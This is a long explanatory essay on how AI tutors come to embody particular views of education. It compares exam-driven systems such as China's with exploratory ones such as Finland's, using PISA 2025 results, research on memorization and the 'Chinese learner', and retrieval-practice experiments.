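# Whose educational values AI tutors should carry in exam-driven and exploratory school systems

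## How an AI tutor comes to carry educational values

An AI tutor is a program that helps students learn through conversation, for example by answering a question or responding to a half-finished solution. It runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. The best-known language models are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some AI tutors are products for schools, but a general chatbot also acts as one when a student uses it for help with biology homework.

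In the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, 46% of 15-year-olds use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's international test and survey. Only 14% never or almost never use them for schoolwork, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. That share varies by country, from 4% in Vietnam to almost 40% in Japan, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

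An AI tutor can reply to a student by giving the answer, explaining it, drilling it, asking a question, or suggesting that the student go and find out. School systems disagree about which of these is good teaching. Some emphasize memorization and exam preparation, while others emphasize projects and the student's own questions. A tutor that favors one kind of reply therefore favors a particular view of education, whether or not its developers intended this.

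### One request, four replies

Suppose two 17-year-olds each send an AI tutor the message, "Just give me the twenty facts on photosynthesis I must know." The tutor can't tell from the message that one student lives in China and takes the college entrance exam in three weeks, while the other lives in Finland and is starting an open project, for which the teacher has set a broad theme and let the student choose the question.

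The tutor could send the list of twenty facts, including that chlorophyll absorbs mainly red and blue light and that the oxygen plants release comes from water. This reply saves the student time and respects their judgment about what help they need. It also helps an exam candidate cover the material, since they could lose a mark for a fact missing from the list.

The tutor could instead turn the twenty facts into a quiz, asking where the oxygen comes from, waiting for an answer, correcting it, and returning later to whatever the student missed. The value here is recall secure enough to work in an exam, where the student has no tutor to consult. The student has to do some of the work they were trying to avoid by saying "just give me".

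A tutor could instead ask a Socratic question, one that leads a student to reason toward an answer. For example, a potted tree gains many kilograms over a few years while the soil loses almost nothing, so where does the tree's mass come from? A student who works out that it comes mostly from carbon dioxide and water has understood something that a student can miss while learning twenty separate facts. But this reasoning takes time, and the lesson may cover only two of those facts.

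Finally, the tutor could suggest an investigation in which the student puts pondweed under a lamp, moves the lamp, counts the bubbles, and thinks about what else might change the rate. This encourages curiosity and independence, and gives the student practice in finding a question worth asking.

Knowing whether a student is in China or Finland helps a tutor guess which reply to give, but it does not settle what would help that student or what the help should be for. The list and the quiz are not always right for China, nor the other two replies for Finland. The Chinese student may have memorized the facts twice already and be losing marks on problems that need reasoning. The Finnish student may need twenty facts before any interesting project comes to mind.

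### Where a view of education enters

The earliest choice is which text to train the language model on, and developers make it before anyone has thought about tutoring. They use an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, note that this text leans heavily toward questions followed by answers. Many developers also filter pages by how educational they look. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one such filter. Its developers had a language model score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, then trained a smaller program to imitate the scores and ran it over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They told the scoring model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages.

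The scoring instructions give one point to a page that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and another to a page that could pass for a textbook chapter, with exercises and solutions. They do not specify whose curricula. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) used the same instructions to choose text in other languages, adding only information about the language.

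Such a filter scores pages partly on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose on all three filters they tried, and between 5% and just over 7% of pages, depending on the filter, passed the usual cut-off only after the rewrite. Pages on some subjects, including science, also scored well above others. "Educational" in this sense is close to "encyclopedic", which fits the list of twenty facts better than the pondweed. But the study measured only which pages pass the filter, so it is a guess that a model trained on them would also teach in an encyclopedic way. Data engineers make the choice at this stage, and they had their own measure of success. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that models trained on the filtered text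 did better on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Next, people or other AI systems compare or score replies, and developers train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. General chatbots are judged on helpfulness. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a Google report, that helpfulness may often be at odds with learning, because a student can collect the homework answer and skip the practice. Macina and colleagues explain that raters usually judge one reply at a time, so a question whose value appears only several turns later is rated below an answer that is useful at once.

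Developers can seek different judgments about how a tutor should teach, so it matters whom they ask. Jurenka and colleagues began with two UK workshops, one for 60 learners, most of them university students, and one for 34 educators, mainly high-school teachers. They then interviewed six teachers and academics to produce principles such as not giving away solutions prematurely, and wrote their training conversations to fit these principles. They acknowledge that views of AI in education probably differ a good deal between cultures. Workshop participants also complained that tutors, human or AI, did not know what particular exam boards require, the knowledge the Chinese candidate would most want a tutor to have.

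Other teams build in the judgment differently. For *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), people compared pairs of tutor replies to show which qualities they valued, from a set that includes the tutor's tone and whether the reply reveals the answer. In *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), the judge is a language model, and part of its score follows Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering at the bottom to creating at the top. A tutor trained that way will presumably use less drill, because someone chose a scale on which drill ranks low.

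After a model is trained, a developer or school can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the student types anything. The student often cannot see this prompt. In the UK classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the prompt instructed the model to act as a mathematics tutor "in a clipped, Socratic style", and added directives that depended on the student's year group and predicted quiz score. Under a biology version of that prompt, both of our 17-year-olds would probably get the question about the tree. But Jurenka and colleagues found that most teaching skill is too subtle to put into written instructions, and that prompting gave inconsistent results because a prompt can move a model only so far from its earlier training. A school that writes its own prompt therefore still inherits the choices of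 the engineers and raters who shaped that training.

Companies also package instructions as modes that students can choose between. An answer mode gives the solution on request, while a guided mode gives hints and questions so that the student works it out. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a guided mode that students can switch on and off mid-conversation. At launch, it consisted of system instructions the company had written with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. So the company decides which modes exist, what counts as guidance and which mode is the default, and the student decides whether to change modes.

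That leaves the student's request, the only one of these choices that the student makes in words. "Just give me" clearly asks for answer mode, but the company has already decided how much weight that request gets. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has them honor user requests unless these conflict with instructions from the developer or OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). In its example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to be taught how to write it, but that changes if the person has expressed a wish to improve. The photosynthesis request could be either case. Anthropic also requires users of its own app to be over 18, so a 17-year-old who follows the rules would use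 Claude only through another company's product, and that company would normally have written its own system prompt.

### Disagreements about facts, aims and authority

People who disagree about how an AI tutor should reply are often arguing about different things. Some of the disagreement is about what makes people learn, such as whether an exam candidate will remember more in three weeks from a list or from a quiz, or whether a student who knows almost nothing about plants can get much out of an investigation. Trials can answer such factual questions, at least for a given kind of student and a given test.

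Better trials would not end the argument, because people also disagree about what learning is for. Suppose a perfect trial found that the quiz earns the candidate four more marks than the Socratic question, but that the question makes the candidate more likely to be reading about plants a year later. A parent who cares about the university place and a biology teacher who cares about biology could accept both results and still want different replies from the tutor.

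The parent and the teacher might agree on the quiz even though the student, who is seventeen and has three weeks left, asked for a list. Whether the student is entitled to the list anyway is a disagreement about who has the authority to choose. That could be the student, the parents, the teacher, the education ministry or the company that runs the tutor, among others. Someone can believe that a choice is wise and still think the wrong party made it.

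An experiment by Macina and colleagues shows how these disagreements are hard to separate in practice. They trained tutors by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and uses a score to learn which ones work. Another language model simulated the student. After each dialogue, the simulated student attempted a new variant of the problem with the tutor's words hidden, so it could draw only on what it had written itself. Tutors trained on the learning score, without any rule against telling, still handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, although hiding their words might have been expected to remove the benefit of doing so. The simulated student gained just as much.

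On the outcomes the experiment measured, telling students the solution and guiding them to it did equally well. The designers still prohibited telling, with a rule that penalizes any dialogue in which the tutor gives the solution away, and they describe the rule as mirroring a core duty of teachers. The rule may be a bet that guiding works better for real students, and perhaps a good one, since a teenager can become lazy and the frozen language model cannot. Evidence for that bet has to come from teenagers. The rule may also express an aim, that students should do their own thinking. The experiment's scoring also contained an implicit aim, because it covered a single problem and so left out the later benefits of independence. As a result, the trained tutors no longer withdrew their help gradually, for instance by assigning independent work.

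Authority gets less attention than the other two and is often settled in one sentence. Google's LearnLM Team (2024) consulted schools, companies and government agencies, and concluded in *LearnLM* that the ideal behavior of an AI tutor is "prohibitively difficult to define" across cultures and philosophies, and that behavior suited to one setting may contradict what suits another. The team left the definition to "the developer or teacher", which leaves the aims open but is quite firm about who decides them. The team also reports that teachers and developers want a tutor to follow instructions such as "do not give away the answer" even if a student tries to get around them. By contrast, an OpenAI employee told Education Week (2025) that the company wants its study mode to be "learner-led".

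### Why leaving the choice open is also a choice

An AI tutor has a default even if its company tries to avoid the question of values by not choosing one, because the tutor will still respond in some way when a student writes. The default is what it does when nobody has told it which kind of help to give.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) examined one such default in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*. In an introductory AI course at a US university, 203 students worked on programming assignments with a chatbot whose entire system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Of its 14,637 replies, 55% gave a complete solution, 40% explained an approach that the student still had to apply, 2% prompted the student to reason, and 0.3% gave a hint. The true share of complete solutions is probably higher, because the classifier that sorted the replies erred mainly by counting full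 solutions as explanations. Students' demands for finished code don't fully account for this pattern, since replies to their conceptual questions also averaged 3.4 on a scale from 0 (no real help) to 4 (a full solution).

The study covered a single course and one small, now dated model, GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may behave differently. Its result is consistent with the LearnLM Team's statement that developers generally tune chatbots "to present information by default". Lee and colleagues do not call this level of help wrong, and whether students would learn more with less help is a separate question. Still, students mostly received solutions even though nobody running the chatbot had decided that they should. A tutor set up the same way would very likely respond to the photosynthesis request by producing the list for both students.

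Making guided mode the default would still involve a choice, since exam candidates would then have to find the switch. The tutor could also first ask whether the student needs the facts for an exam or a project. That may be the least presumptuous reply, but it isn't neutral, because it lets the student's stated purpose decide and gives the teacher no say. It also adds a message, which a student with three weeks left may not want.

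## Exam-driven and exploratory school systems

The exam candidate in China and the project student in Finland come from school systems that people often describe as opposites. In an exam-driven system, a few high-stakes exams decide students' later opportunities and shape daily teaching. An exploratory system has few high-stakes exams before the end of school and gives much room to projects, students' own questions and teachers' judgment. No country fits either type exactly, because each type combines features that can vary separately.

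### Four features that can come apart

People usually distinguish exam-driven from exploratory school systems by how much a single exam decides. If one exam settles which university a student attends, forgetting a fact can hurt the student's chances, and half an hour spent on the mass of a potted tree takes time away from exam preparation.

Who sets the curriculum also matters. When a ministry sets the content, a tutor can work from a published list of what students must know, but when teachers choose much of it, the tutor has to find out from the teacher or the student what the class is doing.

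Some teachers explain a method and have students practice it, while others start with a problem and let students struggle for a while. Exams influence this choice but don't determine it.

The last feature is how much private tutoring students get outside school. Where most families already pay for tutoring, parents will probably judge an AI tutor as they judge human tutors, usually by their children's marks.

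The table roughly classifies eight school systems. The column on lessons is the least reliable because teaching varies between classrooms, whereas exam rules are written down.

| System | Main exams | Curriculum | Lessons | Private tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Senior high entrance at about 15, college entrance at about 18 | National | Teacher-led, much exam practice | Very common, though the state has restricted it since 2021 |
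| South Korea | College entrance at about 18, alongside school grades | National | Mostly teacher-led | Most students |
| India | Board exams at about 15 and 17, plus entrance exams for engineering and medicine | National framework; states and exam boards set syllabuses | Mostly teacher- and textbook-led | Common, with a large coaching industry |
| Singapore | National exams at about 12, 16 and 18 | National | Teacher-led, with structured problem solving | Common |
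| Japan | Senior high entrance at 15, university entrance at 18 | National | Teacher-led, but primary mathematics often starts from a problem | Common |
| Finland | One leaving exam, at about 18, in academic upper secondary schools | National core; municipalities and schools fill it in | Mixed, with some cross-subject projects | Little |
| Estonia | Exams at about 16 and 19 | National framework; schools fill it in | Mixed | Limited |
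| England | GCSEs at 16, A-levels at 18 | National | More explicit teaching of set knowledge since 2010 | A minority of students |

China is the clearest exam-driven case. Some 12.9 million people registered for the college entrance exam in 2026, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026). Students are already sorted at about fifteen. The journalist 艾 (2026) reports in *中考改革四大新看点* that 62.36% went on to a general senior high school, the usual route to university, in 2025. 教育部 (2018), China's Ministry of Education, told schools to follow the national curriculum strictly and not to speed it up or make it harder. A consultant in Shanghai told Hong Kong Free Press, for *China bans exams for six-year-olds as Beijing retools education system* (2021), that no other country has such a strong tutoring culture, though South Korea may be a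 counterexample.

Exams separate the two types of system better than curriculum control does. Finland and Japan both have a national core curriculum, and the difference is in how much it leaves to schools. But exams classify England awkwardly, placing it closer to Singapore than to Finland. English 16-year-olds sit a long series of national papers that Finnish 16-year-olds do not, and Singapore's exams at 16 and 18 grew out of English ones.

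Japan is the clearest example of an exam-driven system whose lessons can look exploratory. Its students compete for places at senior high school and again at university, and many attend cram schools in the evening. Yet a typical Japanese primary mathematics lesson opens with a single problem, which children attempt in their own ways before the teacher compares their methods in front of the class.

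### Reforms that cross the line

Finland does have a high-stakes exam, but it comes late. Students in academic upper secondary schools take the matriculation examination over their last year or two, and since 2020 universities have filled most of their places based on its grades. The 17-year-old with the open photosynthesis project may be months away from their first exam. If they hope to study medicine, they could soon find the list of twenty facts as useful in Helsinki as a student in Shanghai does.

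Singapore has spent almost thirty years trying to make room for creativity inside an exam-driven system. The government launched "Thinking Schools, Learning Nation" in 1997 and in 2005 added "Teach Less, Learn More", which cut content to free time for other kinds of work. More recently it dropped mid-year exams, but it kept the national exam at the end of primary school, and the tutoring industry remains. Singapore has changed its lessons and the number of tests much more than it has changed what the remaining tests decide.

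The Chinese government has also tried for years to reduce drilling. In August 2021 the Education Ministry banned written exams in the first two primary grades and limited the other primary grades to one final exam a semester, according to China Daily's *Ministry reduces number of school exams*. Middle schools could add one midterm. The ministry issued nearly the same limits again in December 2025. A ministry official says in Zou's *Tests cut to reduce pressure on students* (2025) that some schools had still been testing too often in recent years, so the earlier order had evidently not worked very well.

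The Chinese text of the later notice, from the ministry's general office (教育部办公厅, 2025), helps explain why. It covers only routine exams, which it defines to exclude the senior high and college entrance exams. Schools may also hold one or two mock exams in the final year before each entrance exam. Caixin Global's *China is making a necessary shift from ranking to educating* (2026) reports that several cities, including Chengdu and Guangzhou, responded by scrapping their cross-school finals in other grades. But a school that fully complies with the notice must still get its students through both entrance exams, and if it drills less than its neighbors, it puts its own students' places at risk.

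Newer reforms do change the entrance exams themselves. The city of Yinchuan has proposed dropping geography and biology from the senior high entrance total and making the exams in history and three other subjects open-book, according to 艾. Jiuquan, in Gansu province, has cut its scored subjects from ten to six, writes 杨 (2026) in *基础教育纲领性文件出台，孩子上学迎来哪些变化*, a China Youth Daily article. The college entrance exam, meanwhile, has moved from memorized formulas toward practical, real-life problems, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams* (2026). Xinhua is the state news agency, so this is best read as how policymakers want the exam to work.

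China's central authorities went further in guidelines issued at the start of December 2026. The guidelines bar local governments from setting schools admission-rate targets and ban rewards to schools, teachers or students for top scores, 杨 reports. They also call for fewer separate courses and more time for sport, art and practical work. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), they include a daily physical education class and at least two hours of physical activity. Nobody can know yet whether schools will comply, and the 2021 limits are a reason for doubt.

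A developer who added more drill to an AI tutor for Chinese students, believing that China values it, would follow the habits of many schools and families but go against what the government has been ordering for at least five years.

England has moved the other way. From 2010 its governments rewrote the national curriculum around a defined body of knowledge and made GCSE grades depend more on final exams. Sweden's government has also been planning curricula with more weight on facts and basic skills. England also imported Shanghai-style mathematics teaching, in which the whole class moves together through small steps and masters each one before going on. The Star's *Scores bolster case for Shanghai math in British schools* (2019) argues that top scores by Chinese teenagers showed this to be a good move. The argument is weak because those scores came from students in China and don't show how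 the method works with English children and teachers. The scores are from PISA, where much of this mutual borrowing starts.

### PISA 2025

More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 PISA test. They were a sample representing about 33 million 15-year-olds, the OECD's secretary-general, Cormann (2026), said at the launch. Eligible students were aged about 15 years 3 months to 16 years 2 months and attended any kind of school at grade 7 or above, according to the OECD's *The PISA target population and the PISA samples*. Science was the main subject. Students also took tests of reading, mathematics and, for the first time, computational problem solving.

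Schleicher (2026) explains in *PISA 2025* that the test does not affect students' own marks and puts more weight on using knowledge than on recalling it. Students also answer a questionnaire about their attitudes. According to the OECD's *Student attitudes towards learning*, the curiosity questions cover, for example, whether students like learning new things and whether they find it boring, and the perseverance questions cover whether they finish what they start and keep going when work gets hard.

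Schleicher sorts the systems into tenths by their average answers on attitudes, from group 1 (lowest) to group 10 (highest). The scores below come from the OECD's *Executive Summary*. B-S-J-Z stands for Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, the only areas of mainland China that took part.

| System | Science | Reading | Mathematics | Curiosity group | Perseverance group | Belonging group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
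| B-S-J-Z (China) | 597 | 527 | 612 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Singapore | 560 | 535 | 563 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Japan | 538 | 503 | 525 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Estonia | 527 | 499 | 508 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| South Korea | 526 | 501 | 522 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 511 | 494 | 488 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Finland | 504 | 474 | 469 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| OECD average | 482 | 461 | 463 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

This comparison uses the United Kingdom as a proxy for England, which is imperfect because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems. The United Kingdom is still a safer English-speaking choice than the United States, Canada or New Zealand, which each missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards, according to the OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025*. India is not in the results, so the comparison omits one of the world's largest exam-driven systems.

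The exam-driven East Asian systems score very well, but so does Estonia, where private tutoring is far less common than in South Korea. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* shows no statistically significant difference between the two countries' science scores. South Korea is 14 points ahead in mathematics.

The attitude columns fit the two types even less well. Singapore is in group 9 for curiosity and Finland is lower, in group 5, which is not what we would expect if exam pressure reliably reduced curiosity and exploratory schooling reliably produced it. Japan is low on curiosity, as the stereotype predicts, but its students report one of the strongest feelings of belonging at school anywhere, while Singapore's report one of the weaker ones. South Korea and Finland, which people often contrast, are close to each other on both measures.

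The OECD also counted students who are both proficient in the tested subjects and engaged in learning, based on their self-reported curiosity, perseverance, goal setting and help seeking. They make up 14% of students on average across OECD countries, 28% in Singapore and 33% in the four Chinese regions, according to the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025*. These figures count against the idea that high scores must come at the expense of motivation, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because any measure that requires proficiency favors systems where most students are proficient.

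The OECD reports that between 2022 and 2025, the share of students who disagree that learning new things is boring fell in nearly all the school systems (60) and rose in none. In 30 systems it fell by more than ten percentage points. A decline this widespread probably has causes well beyond any one style of schooling.

### What country averages leave out

China's scores in the table come from two rich cities and two rich provinces, and earlier rounds show how much the selection matters. When Shanghai alone took the test in 2009 and 2012, China came top in every subject. In 2015 Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong joined, and China ranked 27th in reading, sixth in mathematics and tenth in science, the South China Morning Post reported. For the 2018 round Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, and China returned to the top. *In the US-China tussle for the best brains*, a South China Morning Post opinion article,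 links this return to the new set of regions, which it says is among the most educated in the country. School reform doesn't work fast enough to explain the change. In Caixin Global's *China tops global education test amid persistent criticism of cherry-picking* (2019), critics object that other countries have to draw their students from a range of regions and social groups. The 2025 scores cover only Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. That doesn't make them false, but a student in rural Gansu may attend a very different kind of school.

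Ranks also mislead because a country can rise without improving its score. The United Kingdom's mathematics score fell by one point between 2022 and 2025, yet the country rose four places. Something similar happened in the United States, where mathematics and science scores stayed flat while most other countries' scores fell, according to Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026).

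The OECD warns against mechanically converting score gaps between countries into years of school. Students of about 15 gain roughly 20 points in a year, so the conversion would put the four Chinese regions more than four and a half years ahead of Finland in science. That would imply that a typical Finnish 15-year-old does the work of a ten-year-old, which is not credible.

Nobody can credit the gaps in PISA scores to one policy, because the scores reflect everything students have learned up to the age of 15, at school, at home and in tutoring centers. The OECD reports that about half of the variation in countries' average scores is associated with national income per person, although the figure is only 9% among OECD countries. The timing of the test may also matter. Chinese and Japanese students take it around the age at which they sit the entrance exam for senior high school, so they may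 be unusually well rehearsed, while Finnish students are still two or three years away from their only national exam. Comparing countries can't separate the effect of exams from that of tutoring, family expectations, teachers or the age of testing, because these all differ between countries at once.

Changes in scores over time don't settle the question either. Finland led the early PISA rounds, and critics of project-based teaching often cite its large later decline. Since 2022 alone, its scores have fallen by 7 points in science, 16 in reading and 15 in mathematics. Over the same three years, Hong Kong, which has a thoroughly exam-driven system, lost 25, 20 and 19 points in those subjects. Exploratory teaching, if it caused Finland's decline, would not explain Hong Kong's larger one over this period.

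The attitude data need even more caution, because they rest on what students say about themselves. OECD notes that cultural norms affect how students understand the questions and how they answer. One curiosity question is whether students feel more curious than most people they know, and a teenager who has learned not to boast may well say no, however curious they are. Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are all in group 10 for both curiosity and perseverance, while the Netherlands and Czechia are in group 1 for both. It seems at least as likely that students in these places use the answer scale differently as that Latin American teenagers are so much keener to learn. Japan's low placing and Singapore's high one are therefore weak evidence that Japanese schools dampen curiosity or that Singapore's reforms have worked.

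Students also vary widely around their country's average. In science, the OECD reports a gap of 258 points between students at the 90th and 10th percentiles in the average OECD country, more than twice the 124-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring OECD countries. Motivation varies a great deal too. On average across the OECD, 86% of the most persevering quarter of students say they like learning new things, compared with 47% of the least persevering quarter. A tutor that adapted only to a student's country would miss most of the variation, at least in test scores.

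These figures measure how differently students perform and feel. PISA doesn't directly measure how far people disagree about what education should be, but that disagreement is easy to find. When Yinchuan proposed a new entrance exam with fewer scored subjects and less memorization, many parents welcomed it. The city would normally have announced such a change three years ahead, but parents of eighth-graders persuaded officials to apply it sooner so that their own children would benefit, 艾 reports. Other Chinese parents pay for extra lessons or buy an apartment near a sought-after school, which Hong Kong Free Press says has pushed up house prices.

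## Memorization, rote learning and understanding

Many parents in Yinchuan welcomed the prospect of an entrance exam with less memorization. But people use the word "memorization" for several activities, and some help a student much more than others. Someone who asks an AI tutor for drill could mean any of these activities.

Rote learning is repeating material until one can reproduce it, without aiming to understand it. Chan and Mousley (2005), in *Using Word Problems in Malaysian Mathematics Education*, describe an example from a Malaysian college. Students were using the compound interest formula, in which *k* is the number of times a year the bank pays interest. The teacher asked what *k* would be if the bank paid quarterly, and one student said three, apparently because a quarter of a year lasts three months. The students were most interested in copying and memorizing the right values: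 1 for annual payments, 2 for semi-annual, 4 for quarterly, and 12 for monthly. Someone who knows only that list would not know what value to use for a bank that pays every two months.

Memorizing in order to understand can look like rote learning to an observer, but the learner repeats a text expecting to see more in it each time. According to Yu (2010), in *Text Memorisation in China*, foreign-language teachers in mainland China widely use text memorization. A student who recites an English story every morning for a week might notice only on the fourth morning why the writer changes tense halfway through.

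Retrieval practice means strengthening memory by recalling material instead of rereading it. Biology students do this when they close their books, write down everything they remember about photosynthesis, and then check their books. Fluency in basic facts means recalling them quickly and with almost no effort. A student who knows at once that 7 × 8 is 56 can simplify a fraction without stopping to work out the product.

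A teenager muttering formulas on a bus could be doing any of these things.

### The paradox of the Chinese learner

Western educators have often taken repetition by Chinese students for rote learning. Chan and Mousley cite a 1987 survey of 145 lecturers at an Australian university, in which more than a third thought that Asian students used only a "surface" approach, memorizing isolated facts and fragments of arguments. Researchers generally expected this approach to produce poor results, yet students from Chinese-speaking places kept doing very well in international tests, and Hong Kong came first in mathematics in PISA 2003. In their edited collection *The Chinese Learner*, Watkins and Biggs (1996) asked how students whose schooling seemed to depend so heavily on rote memorization could so often outperform their Western peers, a puzzle known as the "paradox of the Chinese learner".

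In one chapter of that book, Ference Marton, Gloria Dall'Alba and Tse Lai Kun offer an answer based on interviews with teacher educators, who described repeating a text as a way of understanding it. One interviewee, quoted by Chan and Mousley, says that "each time I repeat, I would have some new idea of understanding". On this account, readers focus on a different aspect of the text with each repetition, so they understand it more fully as the words become familiar. If this is right, the Australian lecturers misunderstood why their students repeated things.

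Biggs and Watkins added that learners everywhere repeat things when they think the task demands it, and that Chinese learners face such tasks more often, presumably including learning to write several thousand characters. The idea that recitation and thought need each other is much older than the paradox. The twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi taught that people who recite without thinking will not appreciate the meaning, and that people who think without reciting will have a precarious understanding.

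The interviews leave open whether memorization or understanding should come first. Marton, Wen and Cheung Wong (2005), in *Read a hundred times and the meaning will appear*, describe earlier research on high school students. Some of the students did not distinguish memorizing from understanding. Others, older on average, did and put the two in a sequence.

In *Paradox Lost*, Morrison (2006) accepts the test results but doubts many of the conclusions researchers have drawn from them. Marton and colleagues interviewed 18 people, too few to represent a population of more than a billion. Many of the other English-language studies covered students in Hong Kong or Taiwan, or Chinese students living abroad, and mainland China did not take part in PISA 2003. Morrison thinks that looking for the characteristics of "the Chinese learner" makes about as much sense as looking for those of "the African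 learner". *Problematizing the construct of 'the Chinese learner'*, which draws on ethnographic research in mainland universities, argues that much of this literature stereotypes students as passive, uncritical and too reliant on the teacher.

Morrison also lists ten possible explanations of the high scores, and in several of them the students' way of memorizing contributes little. In one study he cites, fifth graders in Taipei spent an average of 78 minutes a day on homework, against 20 minutes in Minneapolis. With that much more work, even an inefficient method might produce good results. The tests may also have suited what Chinese schools teach. In one comparison, Chinese students were well ahead of American students in computation and simple problems, but there was no appreciable difference on more complex, open-ended ones.

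Some of the memorization is rote. In Macao, Morrison and a colleague found students who learned material for a test and then forgot it. One respondent said that "after testing they forget all". The interviews with teacher educators are good evidence that repetition can aid understanding, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so for a sixteen-year-old studying for a test, since people who train teachers have probably thought harder than most about how they learn.

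### What PISA found about memorization

In the 2012 round of PISA, far more students reported how they learn, though only in mathematics and only through a questionnaire. Each of four questions offered three statements about studying mathematics, and students picked the one that described them best. One statement was about memorization, one was about what researchers call elaboration (such as relating new ideas to familiar ones or looking for new ways to get an answer), and one was about control (planning what to learn and checking what one has not yet understood). A student's memorization score was the number of memorization statements picked, from zero to four.

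Only one of the four memorization statements, learning "as much as I can by heart" before a mathematics test, describes rote learning. The other three describe checking whether one remembers earlier work, going over problems until one could solve them asleep, and going through examples again and again. In the OECD working paper *How teachers teach and students learn*, Echazarra, Salinas and colleagues (2016) consider these three closer to drill and practice.

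Students in Japan (12%), South Korea (17%) and Hong Kong (10%) chose the by-heart statement less often than students in the United States (29%), Australia (35%) and the United Kingdom (37%), which does not match the usual picture of East Asia. In Finland, the usual example of an exploratory system, 32% chose it. But Shanghai, at 25%, was above the OECD average of 21%, and further south the figures ranged from 5% in Vietnam to 46% in Thailand. It would be hard to make a general statement about "Asian students" that fits all these figures.

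Echazarra and colleagues then compared students' answers with their success on 84 mathematics problems. Memorization made little difference on the easiest problems. Each additional memorization statement that a student picked was associated with about 10% lower odds of a correct answer on problems of medium difficulty, and more than 20% lower odds on the hardest. On the five hardest problems, students who never picked a memorization statement were about three times as likely to succeed as those who picked one every time. By contrast, on the sample problems, elaboration was associated with lower odds of success on an easy question about a bar chart and higher odds on a geometry question that only 3% of students got right.

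The OECD's *Ten Questions for Mathematics Teachers* (2016) warns that data from a single point in time cannot show cause and effect, so the link between memorization and weaker performance on hard mathematics does not prove that memorizing is harmful. Struggling with mathematics could well lead students to memorize. Students who were anxious about mathematics, or had little confidence in it, picked the memorization statements more often, and those who can't follow the reasoning may have no other option. The OECD also found that students who drilled did better on hard problems than those who simply learned things by heart, so the overall memorization score combines habits that probably should be treated separately.

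Another difficulty is that students had to choose between memorization, elaboration and control on the questionnaire, so their three scores always add up to four. A Japanese student who memorizes for an hour every evening, but thinks planning is more important, could get a memorization score of zero. The low scores for Japan and South Korea therefore show that students preferred other descriptions of themselves, which does not necessarily mean that they memorize little.

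A later analysis of the same data looked at how students combined strategies instead of scoring each strategy separately. It covered Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. About half of the students mostly planned and checked their understanding, but also memorized. For 17%, memorization played a larger part, though they also planned and checked. Another 16% combined planning and checking with elaboration, and 10% relied on elaboration alone. No group relied on memorization alone. Students who combined planning and checking with either memorization or elaboration had higher mathematics scores. These results fit neither the old stereotype of rote learning nor the newer claim that East Asian students have given up memorizing.

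The statements probably don't mean the same thing everywhere. Judging by Marton's interviewees, a student in Shanghai may go through examples again and again to understand them, while a student in Manchester may pick the same statement to describe giving up on understanding. Students who don't distinguish memorizing from understanding can't meaningfully choose between them. Even the meaning of "as much as I can" depends on what a student's classmates do. Making students choose does prevent those who tend to agree with everything from raising all their scores at once. Still, the differences between countries are weaker evidence than the pattern across easy and hard problems, and neither shows what would happen if a particular student started drilling.

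### How recall and spacing strengthen memory

Practicing recall can help students remember a text longer than rereading it does. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they could remember of the other, without being told what they had missed. On a final test five minutes later, students recalled 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had practiced recalling. Among students who took the final test after two days instead, the order reversed, with 54% for rereading and 68% for recall. Among those tested after a week, the figures were 42% and 56%.

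In a second experiment, 180 students each learned one passage in four periods, which they spent in one of three ways.

| How students spent the four periods | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in all four | 83% | 40% |
| Reading in three, recalling in one | 78% | 56% |
| Reading in one, recalling in three | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read went through the passage about 14 times, while those who had just one reading period read it about three times. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a recall period lasted ten minutes and a reading period only five. But the same reversal appeared in the first experiment, where both activities got the same amount of time.

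Students who had only read the passage were the most confident that they would remember it in a week, but they remembered the least. Rereading makes a text feel familiar, and students can easily mistake that familiarity for knowledge. A student who asks a tutor for a list to read through may therefore be asking for the less effective method because it feels more effective.

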